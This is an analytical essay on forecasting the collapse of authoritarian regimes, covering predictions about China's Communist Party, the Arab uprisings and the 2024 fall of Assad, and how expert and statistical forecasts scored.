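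Gordon Chang, an American lawyer who had worked in Shanghai, set the best-known deadline. In *The Coming Collapse of China*, Chang (2001) gave the People's Republic "five years, perhaps ten". His foreword to the 2002 edition lists the pressures he had in mind:

- The government was keeping the economy going with deficits it could not sustain.
- China had just joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), and foreign competition would bankrupt firms and put millions out of work.
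- The Party was about to change its leaders, and neither of the two earlier transitions had gone to plan.
- The world economy was turning down at the worst moment.

Chang thought China could have coped with any one of these problems but not with all of them together. He predicted that a small incident in a village or town would then get out of control. He pointed to the north-eastern city of Liaoyang, where workers from more than twenty factories had marched together in March 2002.

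Official growth rose after China joined the WTO and was at least 10 per cent in every year from 2003 to 2007. The change of leaders went ahead. In Liaoyang the authorities jailed two organisers and paid workers some of the wages they were owed, and the protests did not spread. On 29 December 2011, shortly before his ten-year deadline, Chang published a "2012 edition" of the forecast in *Foreign Policy*. The Diplomat's *Why Do People Keep Predicting China's Collapse?* quotes him admitting that he had been wrong and telling readers to bet on the Party falling in 2012.

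In an early review, *Imminent Collapse or Tolerable Instability?*, the Taiwanese sociologist Jieh-min Wu (2002) criticized Chang for never defining collapse, which could mean a change of regime, the break-up of the state or social chaos. Wu expected slow decay instead, because most Chinese people, without an alternative they could agree on, would see the end of Party rule as against their interests and put up with the instability.

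### Forecasts that growth would bring democracy

Henry Rowen, an economist at Stanford University, predicted in 1996 that Freedom House would rate China at least Partly Free by 2015. Freedom House is an American organisation that rates countries Free, Partly Free or Not Free based on their political rights and civil liberties. Rowen (2001) repeated the reasoning in *The Growth of Freedoms in China* but moved the date to 2020. In 1998, all 31 countries with an average income above $7,500 were at least Partly Free, excluding those that had grown rich by exporting oil or other raw materials. China would reach that income by 2020 if its incomes grew by 4.5 per cent a year.

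In 2007 Rowen returned to his forecast for 2015 and added that China would be Free by 2025, according to the Stanford summary of *When will the Chinese people be free?* The political scientist Minxin Pei replied in *How Will China Democratize* that it was too early to name a date, and that scholars would do better to ask how China might become free.

Rowen underestimated China's economic growth. His figures imply an income of about $3,000 in 2000. Since China grew by 9 per cent a year or more, that income would have passed $7,500 around 2010. His political forecast still failed. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives China 9 points out of 100 and rates it Not Free.

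Rowen acknowledged the objections that no strong theory supported the link between income and democracy and that China might be different. He answered that the link was a strong empirical regularity, and that people had also called other countries different before those countries became democratic. But his evidence could not show that growth makes dictatorships fall. Suppose that 2 per cent of dictatorships become democracies each year, whether rich or poor, that 5 per cent of poor democracies become dictatorships again each year, and that rich democracies never do. In the long run, about 29 per cent of poor countries and nearly all rich ones will be democratic. A chart of those countries would look much like Rowen's, even though no dictatorship became more likely to fall as it grew richer. At that 2 per cent rate, a rich dictatorship in 1996 would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of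 becoming democratic by 2015.

Bruce Gilley, a political scientist, predicted in *China's Democratic Future* (2004) that a democratic transition would come around 2020 and no later than 2030. Mertha's (2006) review places him firmly among those who expect democracy to come from the elite. In *The Young and the Restless* (2019), Gilley stood by his dates but put more weight on pressure from below, from young men in smaller cities who had little stake in the system. He also reported that provincial officials were suggesting that Xi Jinping, Party leader since 2012, should retire in 2022, by quoting an ancient story about a ruler who refused to rotate the guards when the melons ripened.

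Xi took a third term that October and filled the Politburo Standing Committee with allies. Protests against Covid controls broke out in several cities a month later but did not threaten the Party's rule. Gilley had accepted that the statistics favoured the regime, and argued that a forecast is interesting only if it is made before the odds have shifted. That is a fair defence of an unlikely forecast, but he never said how unlikely his was, and "no later than 2030" sounds like near certainty.

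Rowen and Gilley also predicted different events. Singapore was Partly Free in 1998 under a party that had governed since 1959, so China could have met Rowen's lower target without a regime collapse. The transition Gilley expected would normally count as a collapse, because other parties could then win power.

### The case for durability

Yasheng Huang, a political scientist, answered Goldstone in the same issue of *Foreign Policy* with "Why China Will Not Collapse". He argued that provincial leaders were unlikely to lead a break-up because Beijing still appointed and dismissed them, even though it had given the provinces much more say over the economy.

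The most influential argument that the regime would last came from Andrew Nathan, a political scientist at Columbia University who had expected the Party to fall after 1989. In *Authoritarian Resilience* (2003), he argued that the regime had become institutionalised, meaning that rules and organisations increasingly constrained its leaders. Officials were promoted more for competence and less for factional ties, government agencies had clearer responsibilities, and citizens had more ways to complain. Most importantly, the Party seemed to have solved the problem of leadership succession.

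Hu Jintao had been heir apparent for ten years when he replaced Jiang Zemin as general secretary in November 2002. One earlier heir had died in prison under Mao Zedong, another had died in a plane crash while fleeing, and Deng Xiaoping, who dominated the Party after Mao, had dismissed two he chose himself. In 1997 the Politburo, the Party's leading committee, had agreed not to reappoint anyone over 70, and the army had no influence on the handover to Hu.

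Nathan's one prediction precise enough to check was that the transition would end in March 2003 with Hu as chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Jiang kept that post, the most important job and the one where the new rules were weakest, until September 2004.

Nathan also cited a 1993 survey in which 94 per cent of respondents agreed that they should trust and obey the government. Kuran's work on preference falsification is a reason to discount that figure, since some respondents may have hidden their views, though they would still be no threat to the regime until others spoke up. Gilley replied in *China's Changing of the Guard* (2003) that the Party's institutions still fell far short of what a fast-modernising country needed.

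In 2018 Xi abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. Nathan and Joseph Fewsmith, of Boston University, debated what this meant in *Authoritarian Resilience Revisited* (2019). Fewsmith argued that the rules had never constrained the leaders, and that Xi had only exposed how the Party had always worked. Jiang, for example, used the age limit of 70 to remove one rival in 1997, though he was 71 himself, and lowered it in 2002 to remove another. Nathan replied that Xi was following and even strengthening Party institutions, since he purged his rivals through the anti-corruption commission, a long-established body with accepted procedures.

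Fewsmith is more convincing on succession, because a rule that the top leader can suspend for himself does little to constrain him. If he is right, Nathan's forecast was correct but part of the reasoning behind it was wrong. The Party survived without orderly succession, as it had under Mao.

By then Nathan had doubts of his own. In *Authoritarian Impermanence*, Nathan (2009) compared the regime to acrobats on a high wire who could not risk slipping. Democracies can dismiss an unpopular government without changing the system, whereas the Party has to prevent every serious crisis from becoming a crisis of the regime. He still thought China would not follow the Soviet path, because it wasn't in an arms race it couldn't afford, its minorities were a small part of the population, and its provinces had no constitutional right to secede.

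### The Soviet lesson and Shambaugh's change of mind

Chinese Communist Party researchers spent more than a decade studying why the Soviet Communist Party fell. David Shambaugh, a political scientist at George Washington University, described their work in *China's Communist Party: Atrophy and Adaptation* (2008). According to the Taipei Times review of the book, they concluded that Gorbachev triggered the collapse, but that the Soviet system was already top-heavy, dogmatic and inflexible, and that his reforms came too late and then moved too fast. They also studied North Korea, Cuba, Singapore and the Nationalist Party's loss of its monopoly in Taiwan.

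The research led the Party to adopt a Central Committee decision in 2004 on strengthening its capacity to rule, and to introduce regular evaluation and mid-career training for officials. It continued to forbid any organised opposition. Shambaugh thought the Party was adapting well enough to survive. He called it "a reasonably strong and resilient institution" whose problems did not threaten systemic collapse, in a passage quoted by the economist Arthur Kroeber in ChinaFile.

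In March 2015 Shambaugh wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the "endgame" of communist rule had begun, and that it would probably be protracted, messy and violent. The essay, "The Coming Chinese Crackup", gave five signs, which Paul Levine sets out in American Diplomacy:

- Rich Chinese were preparing to leave. In one survey, 64 per cent of the wealthiest were emigrating or planning to.
- Repression of the press, universities, lawyers and minorities had grown sharply, which he took as a sign of insecurity.
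- Officials repeated Party slogans without conviction.
- Corruption ran through the Party, the army and society.
- The economy was stuck, and vested interests were blocking Xi's reforms.

Shambaugh had known about most of these problems in 2008, but policy had since changed direction. On his account, the Party had loosened cautiously under Jiang, tightened from about 2008 and tightened much further under Xi. He had always held that a party which stops adapting decays. His 2008 book reported what he took to be the Party's own main conclusion from the Soviet collapse, that an ossified party-state with a dogmatic ideology, a stagnant economy and little contact with the world was bound to fail. He could therefore reverse his forecast in response to the new evidence of repression without changing his theory.

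The theory itself is doubtful, because North Korea and Cuba fitted that description better than China ever did and both regimes survived. Xi also drew a different lesson from the Soviet collapse, blaming Soviet leaders for lacking the nerve to defend their party. The events of 1988 to 1991 support him at least on timing, because the Soviet Party lost control after Gorbachev loosened its grip.

Critics also attacked Shambaugh's reading of the signs. Kroeber said that a crackdown could equally be a sign of confidence, and that registrations of new private businesses had risen 45 per cent in a year, which did not suggest that entrepreneurs had given up. A reply published by the Lowy Institute observed that the elite had been moving money and children abroad since the 1980s, which means that this behaviour can't show that the end is near. The National's *Don't write off China's ruling party just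 yet* added that Shambaugh had predicted in 2012 that Xi would be a weak leader.

### How the forecasts score

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstone | 1995 | Collapse | 2010 | False alarm |
| Chang | 2001 | Collapse | 2011 | False alarm |
| Chang | 2011 | The Party falls | End of 2012 | False alarm |
| Shambaugh | 2015 | The final phase of Party rule has begun | None | Cannot be scored |
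| Rowen | 1996 | Freedom House rates China Partly Free | 2015 | Wrong |
| Rowen | 2007 | Freedom House rates China Free | 2025 | Wrong |
| Gilley | 2004 | Democratic transition | Around 2020, at latest 2030 | First date missed, second still open |
| Huang | 1995 | No collapse | None | Correct so far |
| Nathan | 2003 | The regime is resilient | None | Correct so far |
| Shambaugh | 2008 | No real possibility of collapse | None | Correct so far |

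None of these forecasters stated a probability. If "will collapse" means 90 per cent, Goldstone's forecast and both of Chang's get a Brier score of 0.81. The average collapse rate since 1946 would have given probabilities of 53 per cent for Goldstone's fifteen years, 39 per cent for Chang's ten and 5 per cent for 2012, which score 0.28, 0.15 and 0.002. Goldstone's forecast was less extreme than it looks, because at that rate a dictatorship is slightly more likely than not to fall within fifteen years. He was wrong to be so sure that China was no more durable than average.

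The durability forecasts look better than the collapse forecasts. A forecast of a 10 per cent chance of collapse over Chang's decade would have earned a Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect. But every score depends on the same event, the Party's survival, so together they are close to a single observation. The durability forecasters also set no deadline, so their claim that the regime is "resilient" is as hard to disprove as the claim that it is "in its final phase".

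### Why strain did not become a loss of power

Forecasters who predicted collapse were often right about the strains on China. Chang correctly described banks full of bad loans and state firms that could not pay their debts. The sociologist Ho-fung Hung, who thought the weaknesses Shambaugh described were real, noted in ChinaFile that total debt had risen from 147 per cent of national output in 2008 to more than 282 per cent. Growth has slowed much as Shambaugh expected, from more than 10 per cent a year before 2008 to about 5 per cent in the mid-2020s. Corruption was so widespread that Xi made fighting it his main campaign.

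These forecasts were wrong about how strain would lead to a loss of power. *Sorry, America* (2015), a reply in The National Interest, argues that a slowdown would first have to cause a severe crisis, and the crisis would have to cause widespread grievance. People would then have to blame the regime and act together, and their movement would have to be stronger than the government. The article adds that China had no organised opposition with wide support and no leader who wanted to follow Gorbachev's example.

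Nathan's 2009 version is the most useful because it starts from what happened in 1989. He thought the Party would be in danger if three things came together: many disaffected citizens, an event that convinced them the time had come, and a split in the leadership that weakened the response. To prevent them, the Party cushions people against economic shocks, breaks up organisations before they can connect people in different cities, and keeps its quarrels secret.

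Chang judged the danger to the regime by the number of pressures on it. More pressures make a crisis more likely, since any one of them could start it. But for the regime to fall, every later step must also happen, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a severe slump leads to nationwide protest half the time, the protest splits the leadership half the time, and the army then stands aside half the time. The slump would bring down the regime only one time in eight, so an analyst could be right about the debt and still make a poor forecast.

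The Chinese state also had ways to stop financial strain early. It owned both the big banks and many of their borrowers, and it limited how much money could leave the country. In December 2003 it put $45 billion of its foreign reserves into two of the largest banks.

When a regime faces mass protests and a split leadership, its survival depends in the end on whether the army obeys. China had both in 1989. The Party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, wanted dialogue, and the premier, Li Peng, did not. Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing, but his superiors removed him and the army advanced without him. In Moscow two years later, enough commanders refused to act that the coup against Gorbachev failed.

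The Chinese army serves the Party by doctrine, and Hu Jintao rejected calls from younger officers to make it a national force. In practice, control has depended on the leader's appointments. Fewsmith writes that Deng purged the military command in 1992 because the senior figures Yang Shangkun and his brother Yang Baibing did not support Jiang. Jiang then promoted officers loyal to him, so successfully that Hu never really commanded the army. No uprising tested this arrangement during Hu's ten years in power.

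### The argument over Xi's succession

The strongest collapse argument of 2025 and 2026 concerns the succession to Xi. He is 73, and his third term as general secretary runs until the Party congress due in autumn 2027. The Central Committee did not designate a successor at its October 2025 meeting. In "After Xi" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), the political scientists Tyler Jost and Daniel Mattingly argued that uncertainty over who would follow him was already unsettling Chinese politics.

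Peter Mattis, an analyst of the Chinese security services, argued in ChinaFile in 2015 that collective leadership slows decisions but makes it easier for rivals to step back from a fight. He added that such fights would become more dangerous the more personal Xi made his rule, especially after Xi left power.

Xi has since purged the men who would matter most in such a fight. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the senior vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, whom many had regarded as Xi's closest military ally. The purges may mean that no general can challenge Xi, but they may also mean that he doesn't trust the army and that his successor will inherit a command with few settled loyalties.

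Those who expect the Party to last also have good evidence. Most regimes survive a leader's death in office, and party regimes survive changes of leader more easily than personal dictatorships do. "The Real China Model" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), by Kroeber and the analyst Dan Wang, argued that China's industrial strength would outlast its economic troubles because it rested on power grids, transport networks and an experienced manufacturing workforce. If so, a slump severe enough to start the chain is less likely than it appears from the debt figures.

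The closest precedent is Mao's death in September 1976. Mao had dominated the Party more completely than Xi does, and his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, had little standing of his own. Within a month Hua and senior military figures had arrested Mao's widow and her allies. Deng pushed Hua aside over the next few years, and the Party stayed in power throughout.

How far that precedent applies depends on who could settle a dispute after Xi. In 1976 the Party still had veterans of the revolution, such as Marshal Ye Jianying, whom both soldiers and officials would obey. Today's retired leaders have no comparable authority. A named successor with experience of commanding the army would reduce the risk of a dispute. Hu Jintao and Xi each spent at least two years as a civilian vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission before taking over, but in October 2025 the Central Committee gave the vacant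 vice-chairmanship to a general rather than a civilian.

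## The Arab uprisings and the fall of Assad: when predictions of durability failed

At the end of 2010, Muammar Gaddafi had been in power in Libya for 41 years, the Assad family in Syria for 40, Ali Abdullah Saleh in Yemen for 32, Hosni Mubarak in Egypt for 29 and Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali in Tunisia for 23. Fourteen months later, only Bashar al-Assad was still in power. Specialists had expected the Arab autocracies to last, and many officials then expected Assad to fall within months too. He stayed in power for almost thirteen more years, long enough for most governments to conclude that he had won, and then lost the country in twelve days.

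### Why scholars expected Arab rulers to last

Between the 1970s and the early 2000s democracy spread through Latin America, Eastern Europe and parts of Africa and Asia, but hardly at all in the Middle East. The usual explanations were poverty, weak civic organisations, state control of the economy and Islam. The American political scientist Eva Bellin (2004), in *The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East*, objected that other regions had shared most of these handicaps and had democratised anyway. She argued that the Arab world stood out for the strength of its armies and security services, and for their willingness to crush opposition. Four conditions determine whether such forces hold:

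- **Money.** An army that can't pay its soldiers or supply them with ammunition "disintegrates from within".
- **Foreign support.** A regime that loses its patron loses income and often the will to carry on.
- **Ties to the ruler.** Officers who owe their posts to family, sect or favour expect to be ruined if he falls. Officers who rose by merit under settled rules can imagine a career after him. Bellin calls armies of the first kind patrimonial and the second kind institutionalised.
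- **Protest.** Shooting a large crowd costs an army more, in discipline and reputation, than shooting a small one.

Most Arab regimes looked safe on these measures. The region's governments spent an average of 6.7 per cent of national income on defence in 2000, against 3.8 per cent worldwide. Egypt raised its military budget by 22 per cent in the year it cut subsidies on basic goods by 14 per cent. Western governments kept supporting friendly autocrats after the Cold War because they wanted oil and feared Islamists. Bellin put Syria among the patrimonial cases, noting that Hafez al-Assad, Bashar's father, had given command of the air force to a trusted friend who was not a pilot. She listed the armies of Egypt and Tunisia as institutionalised.

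### What specialists missed in 2011

In December 2010 a Tunisian fruit seller, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials humiliated him, and protests spread across the country. On 13 January a video of soldiers shielding demonstrators from the police went viral. The next day more than 10,000 people filled the main avenue of Tunis, the army told President Ben Ali it would not defend him, and he fled. In terms of Kuran's threshold model, the video had lowered the punishment people expected for protesting.

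Mubarak resigned four weeks later. On 31 January traders on Intrade, a betting exchange in Dublin, gave him a 60 per cent chance of leaving by the end of February, down from 75 per cent a day earlier, before the protests became less bloody (Fortune, 2011). Also on 31 January, an Egyptian army spokesman announced on state television that the armed forces would not use force against the people. Under Bellin's theory, that announcement mattered far more than the decline in bloodshed.

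The best-known post-mortem, by the political scientist Gregory Gause, appeared in *Foreign Affairs* that summer. In *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring* he recalled arguing in 2005 that Washington's Arab allies were stable, and called himself "spectacularly wrong". He thought the specialists had made three mistakes. They had assumed that armies would never break with their rulers, and had largely stopped studying those armies after the coups of the 1950s and 1960s. They had expected economic reform to create new supporters for the regimes, but in Egypt and Tunisia privatisation enriched the presidents' relatives and angered the public. They had also thought that pan-Arab feeling was dormant, but within weeks of Ben Ali's flight Arabs elsewhere were copying Tunisia's protests, though they had not copied Iran's in 2009.

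An article in Good Authority, a political science publication, responds that the field had studied protest, civil society and new media all along. That is a fair defence of the field's choice of topics, but the article cites no forecast of the uprisings made in 2010.

### Which armies fired

Bellin's *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2012) concedes that nobody who wrote on the persistence of Arab authoritarianism, herself included, predicted the collapses of 2011. She maintains that her theory still explains the pattern of those collapses. Wherever large protests broke out, the outcome depended on whether soldiers would shoot, and that depended mainly on the size of the crowds and the officers' ties to the ruler.

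| Country | The army's ties to the ruler | What the army did in 2011 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Small, professional, outside politics | Refused to shoot | Ben Ali fled |
| Egypt | Professional, but with business interests under the regime's protection | Refused to shoot | Mubarak resigned |
| Bahrain | Sunni, like the king, facing mostly Shia crowds | Shot, with Saudi help | The monarchy survived |
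| Syria | Officers mostly Alawite, like Assad, over mostly Sunni troops | Alawite units shot | Assad survived, and civil war followed |

Bellin had classified three of these four armies seven years earlier, so the match between her theory and the outcomes is not only hindsight. Egypt fits least well. The army's businesses gave its generals a reason to defend Mubarak, and Bellin admits that her theory did not settle whether they would. An analyst who had read her article would have known in January 2011 to watch the army, but would have had to guess what it would do.

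The army's choice also determined what kind of change followed in Egypt. The generals removed Mubarak and governed in his place. The Muslim Brotherhood's Mohamed Morsi won the presidency in 2012, and the army overthrew him a year later. Many scholars think the 2011 uprising changed Egypt's leader but left the officers in control.

Neither Gause nor Bellin could have calculated the odds of a wave from the usual base rate. About fifteen Arab states were autocracies in 2011. If each had faced an independent 3.8 per cent risk of collapse per year, three or more would have fallen in fewer than 2 per cent of years. But the risks were not independent, because success in Tunis changed what people in Cairo, Benghazi and Damascus thought possible. Even so, no Arab monarchy fell, which fits monarchies' low collapse rate.

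### Syria, 2011–12: "his days are numbered"

Protests reached Syria in March 2011. President Obama called on Assad to step aside that August, and American and European officials were soon saying that his days were numbered. Ehud Barak, the Israeli defence minister, predicted that the regime would fall "within weeks".

Traders on Intrade were more careful. On 18 August, the day of Obama's statement, they gave Assad a 28.5 per cent chance of losing power by the end of the year, compared with 75 per cent for Gaddafi and 57 per cent for Saleh (The Washington Times, 2011). By 9 February 2012, they gave Assad a 31 per cent chance of losing power by the end of June and a 58 per cent chance of losing it by the end of December (bdnews24, 2012).

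The February prices were too high, but understandably so, because four Arab rulers had gone or were about to go and Assad looked like the next. Bellin thought that if the uprising spread, Assad would have to use his Sunni soldiers, whose defection would be a "mortal peril". Many did desert. But whereas foreign forces had bombed Gaddafi's army in Libya, others came to Syria to fight for Assad. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement that Iran finances, sent fighters. Iran sent officers and recruited Iraqi and Afghan militias, and Russia sent its air force in 2015. By 2020 Assad had retaken every major city, though not the north-western province of Idlib. Russia and Turkey then agreed a ceasefire that stopped the front line from moving.

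### Syria, 2018–24: "he has won"

With the front quiet, Arab governments that had once armed Assad's enemies began to restore relations with him. The Arab League, which had suspended Syria in 2011, readmitted it in May 2023, and Assad attended the league's summit in Saudi Arabia that month. Several European governments were discussing whether to restore relations too. Western governments had long given Syria a low priority and expected the stalemate to continue, according to Prospect. Israeli officials knew that the Syrian army was in poor condition, according to Middle East Forum's *Assad's Army*, but the general impression in Israel was that Russia and Iran would keep the regime safe.

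For six years, until 2024, anyone who forecast each January that Assad would survive the year was right. But it was a mistake to treat the calm of those years as proof that he could defend himself.

### The twelve days

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group with roots in al-Qaeda, governed Idlib and led a coalition of rebel factions. Its offensive began on 27 November 2024. New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad's Army* puts the attackers at 20,000 to 30,000 and government troops at 60,000 or more.

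| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 November | Rebels break through west of Aleppo, and two regiments fall by the afternoon |
| 29 November | Aleppo, the second-largest city, falls almost without a fight |
| 2 December | Damascus dismisses the general whose division was meant to reinforce the front |
| 5 December | Hama falls |
| 6 December | Iraqi militias that had come to help receive orders to leave |
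| 7 December | Rebels enter Homs, Assad pulls his troops back towards Damascus, and Russia calls for a political transition |
| 8 December | Rebels take Damascus, and Assad flees to Russia |

At an air base east of Aleppo, more than 6,000 soldiers waited to form a new line of defence. The order came, but their commander was missing and they scattered.

After Hama fell, many forecasters still expected Assad to survive. Chatham House's *What next for Syria, Assad and HTS?* (2024), published on 6 December, considered another ceasefire the most likely outcome. It noted that his forces had also melted away in eastern Aleppo in 2012, Raqqa in 2013 and Idlib in 2015. He had recovered each time with foreign help, which was no longer coming. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 29 people answered *Will Bashar al-Assad be President of Syria on December 31, 2024?* on 5 and 6 December, and together gave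 him a 70 per cent chance.

The rival site Good Judgment Open did better on a question that a user posed on 2 December. Its final forecast was an 80 per cent chance that Assad would be gone before 2 April. But the question stayed open until the early hours of 8 December, so the last forecasters knew that Homs was falling.

| Forecast | Chance that Assad would go | Deadline | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
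| Intrade, August 2011 | 28.5% | End of 2011 | 0.08 |
| Intrade, February 2012 | 58% | End of 2012 | 0.34 |
| Metaculus, 5–6 December 2024 | 30% | End of 2024 | 0.49 |
| Good Judgment Open, 7–8 December 2024 | 80% | 2 April 2025 | 0.04 |

### Why the army stopped fighting

Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* (2024) describes a conscript, Farhan al-Khouli, whose post near Idlib had three men instead of nine. He earned about $40 a month and sometimes spent all of it on food, because others looted the rations before they arrived. Men with money paid officers $100 to be excused from service. When his commander called on 27 November to say a rebel convoy was coming, Khouli put on civilian clothes and walked away, and the soldiers behind him did the same.

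Gregory Waters, who had tracked the Syrian army for years, wrote *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army* while the offensive was under way. He adds two reforms to the causes of the collapse. The defence ministry wanted a smaller, volunteer army and discharged nearly 25,000 reservists between 2023 and May 2024. Russian advisers had also persuaded senior officers to command from the rear, after nearly 800 of them died in the war's first three years. When the rebels attacked, companies and platoons had to decide for themselves whether to stay.

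Assad's allies were giving him less military support. Israeli strikes, including one on 1 April that killed senior Iranian commanders in Damascus, drove out many of the Iranian advisers who ran much of the Syrian army's command system. Hezbollah withdrew most of its men in October to fight Israel in Lebanon. Russia had sent its best pilots and munitions to Ukraine.

Bad pay and corruption alone can't explain the timing of the collapse, because the army had suffered from both for years. In early 2020 Turkish aircraft and artillery bombarded the army for eight days while Russia mostly held back. It lost more than 400 men, but its lines largely held. The biggest changes after that were the loss of allied commanders and the discharge of experienced soldiers. But the witnesses have reasons to slant their accounts. Deserters under a new government gain nothing by admitting that they once believed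 in Assad, and officers may prefer to blame the allies who left.

It is harder to explain why the Alawite units around Damascus, which still had weapons and the most to lose, did not fight. Bellin's theory implied that such men would defend the regime, and they had good reason to fear its fall. UN investigators reported that about 1,400 people, mostly Alawite civilians, died in massacres and fighting on the coast in March 2025.

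The best explanation so far of the army's collapse is Yezid Sayigh's *Anatomy of a Military Fall* (2024). Assad had an unspoken pact with the Alawites, who lost tens of thousands of men defending him, and he broke it by letting inflation destroy their incomes. New Lines reports that more than 30,000 young Alawites on the coast were evading conscription by the time Damascus fell. Sayigh suspects that the generals gave up on Assad once they sensed that he could no longer obtain foreign troops or money. In Egypt, Algeria and Sudan, armies in the same position removed the president and kept power. Syria's army had never been independent of the Assad family, so its commanders could not take over without him, and HTS dissolved the army.

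Assad's regime fell because it lost money and foreign support, two of the conditions for durability that Bellin identified in 2004. Her 2012 article had set them aside because in 2011 most Arab armies had the means to shoot protesters and differed only in their willingness to do so.

### What a forecaster could have said in mid-2024

Much of this decay was visible before the offensive. Soldiers complained anonymously on Facebook about officers who sold leave, stole food and left positions half empty. On 16 March rebels raided a battalion that had drawn many such complaints, and the battalion lost two tanks. The reservists' discharge and the strike of 1 April were also on record. Forecast International's *Syria at a Crossroads After Assad’s Stunning Collapse* (2024) cites an April bulletin that estimated inflation at 120 per cent.

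Waters is right to describe these signs as clear "in retrospect", because nobody has counted the armies whose soldiers complain just as bitterly and which do not collapse. In mid-2024 Hezbollah was still in Syria, and the discharges suggested that the government was confident its war was over. American intelligence agencies try to judge an army's will to fight, but the Washington Examiner's *Warning signs were there that Assad’s grip in Syria was faltering* (2024) notes that the method is inexact.

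A reasonable forecaster might have put the chance of a major rebel offensive in the next twelve months at one in three, the chance that Assad's allies would then fail to rescue him at one in three, and the chance that the army would break without them at one in two. Multiplied together, these give about 6 per cent. Adding roughly 4 per cent for a coup or any other route brings the total chance of his fall to about 10 per cent. Four of the twelve governments that lost Soviet support fell in four years, which is a similar rate of a little under 10 per cent a year.

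An estimate of 10 per cent is more than twice the base rate, and it should have risen quickly in the autumn. Once Hezbollah left in October, the chance that no one would rescue the regime was perhaps two in three, which raises the chance of collapse to about 15 per cent. After Aleppo fell without a fight, the offensive was under way and the army was already breaking, so the chance of collapse was about 60 per cent. A week later, forecasters on Metaculus put it at about 30 per cent, though only for a collapse by the end of the month.

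### Informed and undefended

The regime fell despite having plenty of information about its citizens. It unblocked Facebook in February 2011, and during the uprising its police forced detainees to hand over their passwords. In October 2011 activists published logs showing that Syria was filtering web traffic with equipment made by an American firm, Blue Coat. Complaining openly was also dangerous in the army, and one colonel told Reuters that he had been questioned at a military court more than once for criticising corruption.

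Syria's security agencies knew the attack was coming. A senior officer told New Lines that his command in Aleppo had intelligence of an offensive planned for November or December. The agencies argued over where it would start, and only military intelligence was right. The army's leaders sent no reinforcements and built no new defences. As in Leipzig in 1989, the state had the information but lacked people willing to act on it.

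Syria is only a limited test of online surveillance, however. HTS had governed Idlib for years, beyond the reach of Assad's police, and surveillance works best against opponents whom the state can arrest. Surveillance may well have helped prevent another uprising in Damascus or Homs.

The quiet at the front misled more people than any intelligence failure did. The lines had not moved since March 2020, which could have meant that Assad's army was strong or that the rebels expected Russia, Iran and Hezbollah to fight for it. The front would have been equally quiet in either case, so nearly five years of calm could not show which explanation was right. For a regime that relies on outside forces, the better evidence is whether those forces are still able and willing to come, and by October 2024 daily news reports showed that Assad's allies were weakened or occupied elsewhere.

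## What experts, statistical models and the cases show about indicators

Somebody noticed warning signs before every collapse described so far. But these famous cases can't show how often the same signs appeared in countries where the regime survived. Measuring that requires forecasting many countries over many years and checking the forecasts against what happened.

### Experts against simple rules

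The American psychologist Philip Tetlock tested expert judgment by recruiting 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics, including journalists, intelligence analysts and foreign policy specialists. Over nearly two decades he asked them questions such as whether Quebec would secede from Canada and whether apartheid would end peacefully in South Africa. They made 82,361 predictions, according to an article quoted by ayjay (2010). That total counts three predictions per question, because the experts rated the likelihood of each of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, as the blogger Jason Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Counted by question, the total is about 27,500.

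Tetlock published the results in 2005. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins stresses that experts forecast poorly but non-experts did worse, and that simple rules and statistical models beat both. Experts answering questions in their own field struggled to outdo specialists from other fields. They also struggled to predict changes of leader more accurately than a forecast that assumed the past rate would continue.

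Tetlock began collecting forecasts in 1987, according to the blog Alf Duran Corner. A rule of always forecasting the average collapse rate for autocracies would not have predicted the Soviet collapse four years later. That rate gives a 22 per cent chance of collapse over five years, for a Brier score of 0.61 if the regime falls. An expert who gave the Soviet regime a 5 per cent chance of collapse would have scored 0.90, which is worse. The rule does well over many questions because it avoids such confident forecasts.

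Tetlock's scale was also too coarse for rare events. An expert who kept to whole numbers could give a collapse no chance or a 10 per cent chance but nothing in between, where the yearly risk for most autocracies lies.

A team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The team's best members, known as superforecasters, were about as accurate as the government's statistical models of instability, according to slides by Parus Analytics. But AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10 and 90 per cent. That range would have excluded the question of whether a typical autocracy would fall within a year, so the tournament is weak evidence on whether anyone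 can tell a 2 per cent risk from a 6 per cent one.

### A model with four variables

The CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force has been building statistical models of political crises since 1995. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes the best-known one. Its first author, Jack Goldstone, predicted in 1995 that China would collapse.

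The team listed 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 and had usable data on 117 of them. For each episode they drew three countries at random from those in the same region that were stable at the time. They then compared conditions in all four countries two years before the crisis, and looked for the smallest set of variables that told the crisis country apart. Four were enough:

- the type of regime, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy
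- infant mortality, relative to the world average
- armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries
- official discrimination against a minority.

Regime type mattered most. Partial autocracies allow either contested elections or broad participation but not both. Other things being equal, their odds of instability were about six times those of full autocracies. Partial democracies with factionalism, where polarised blocs treat politics as winner-takes-all, had 37 times the odds of full autocracies. Measures of public debt, recession and demography did not improve the model, so only one of the three conditions behind Goldstone's forecast for China, a divided elite, has a close counterpart in it.

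The political scientist James Vreeland objected that coders consider low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, when they code factionalism, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and violence, and the effect of regime type stayed the same. That answers most of the objection, but coders who know how a country turned out may still find it easier to see factions there.

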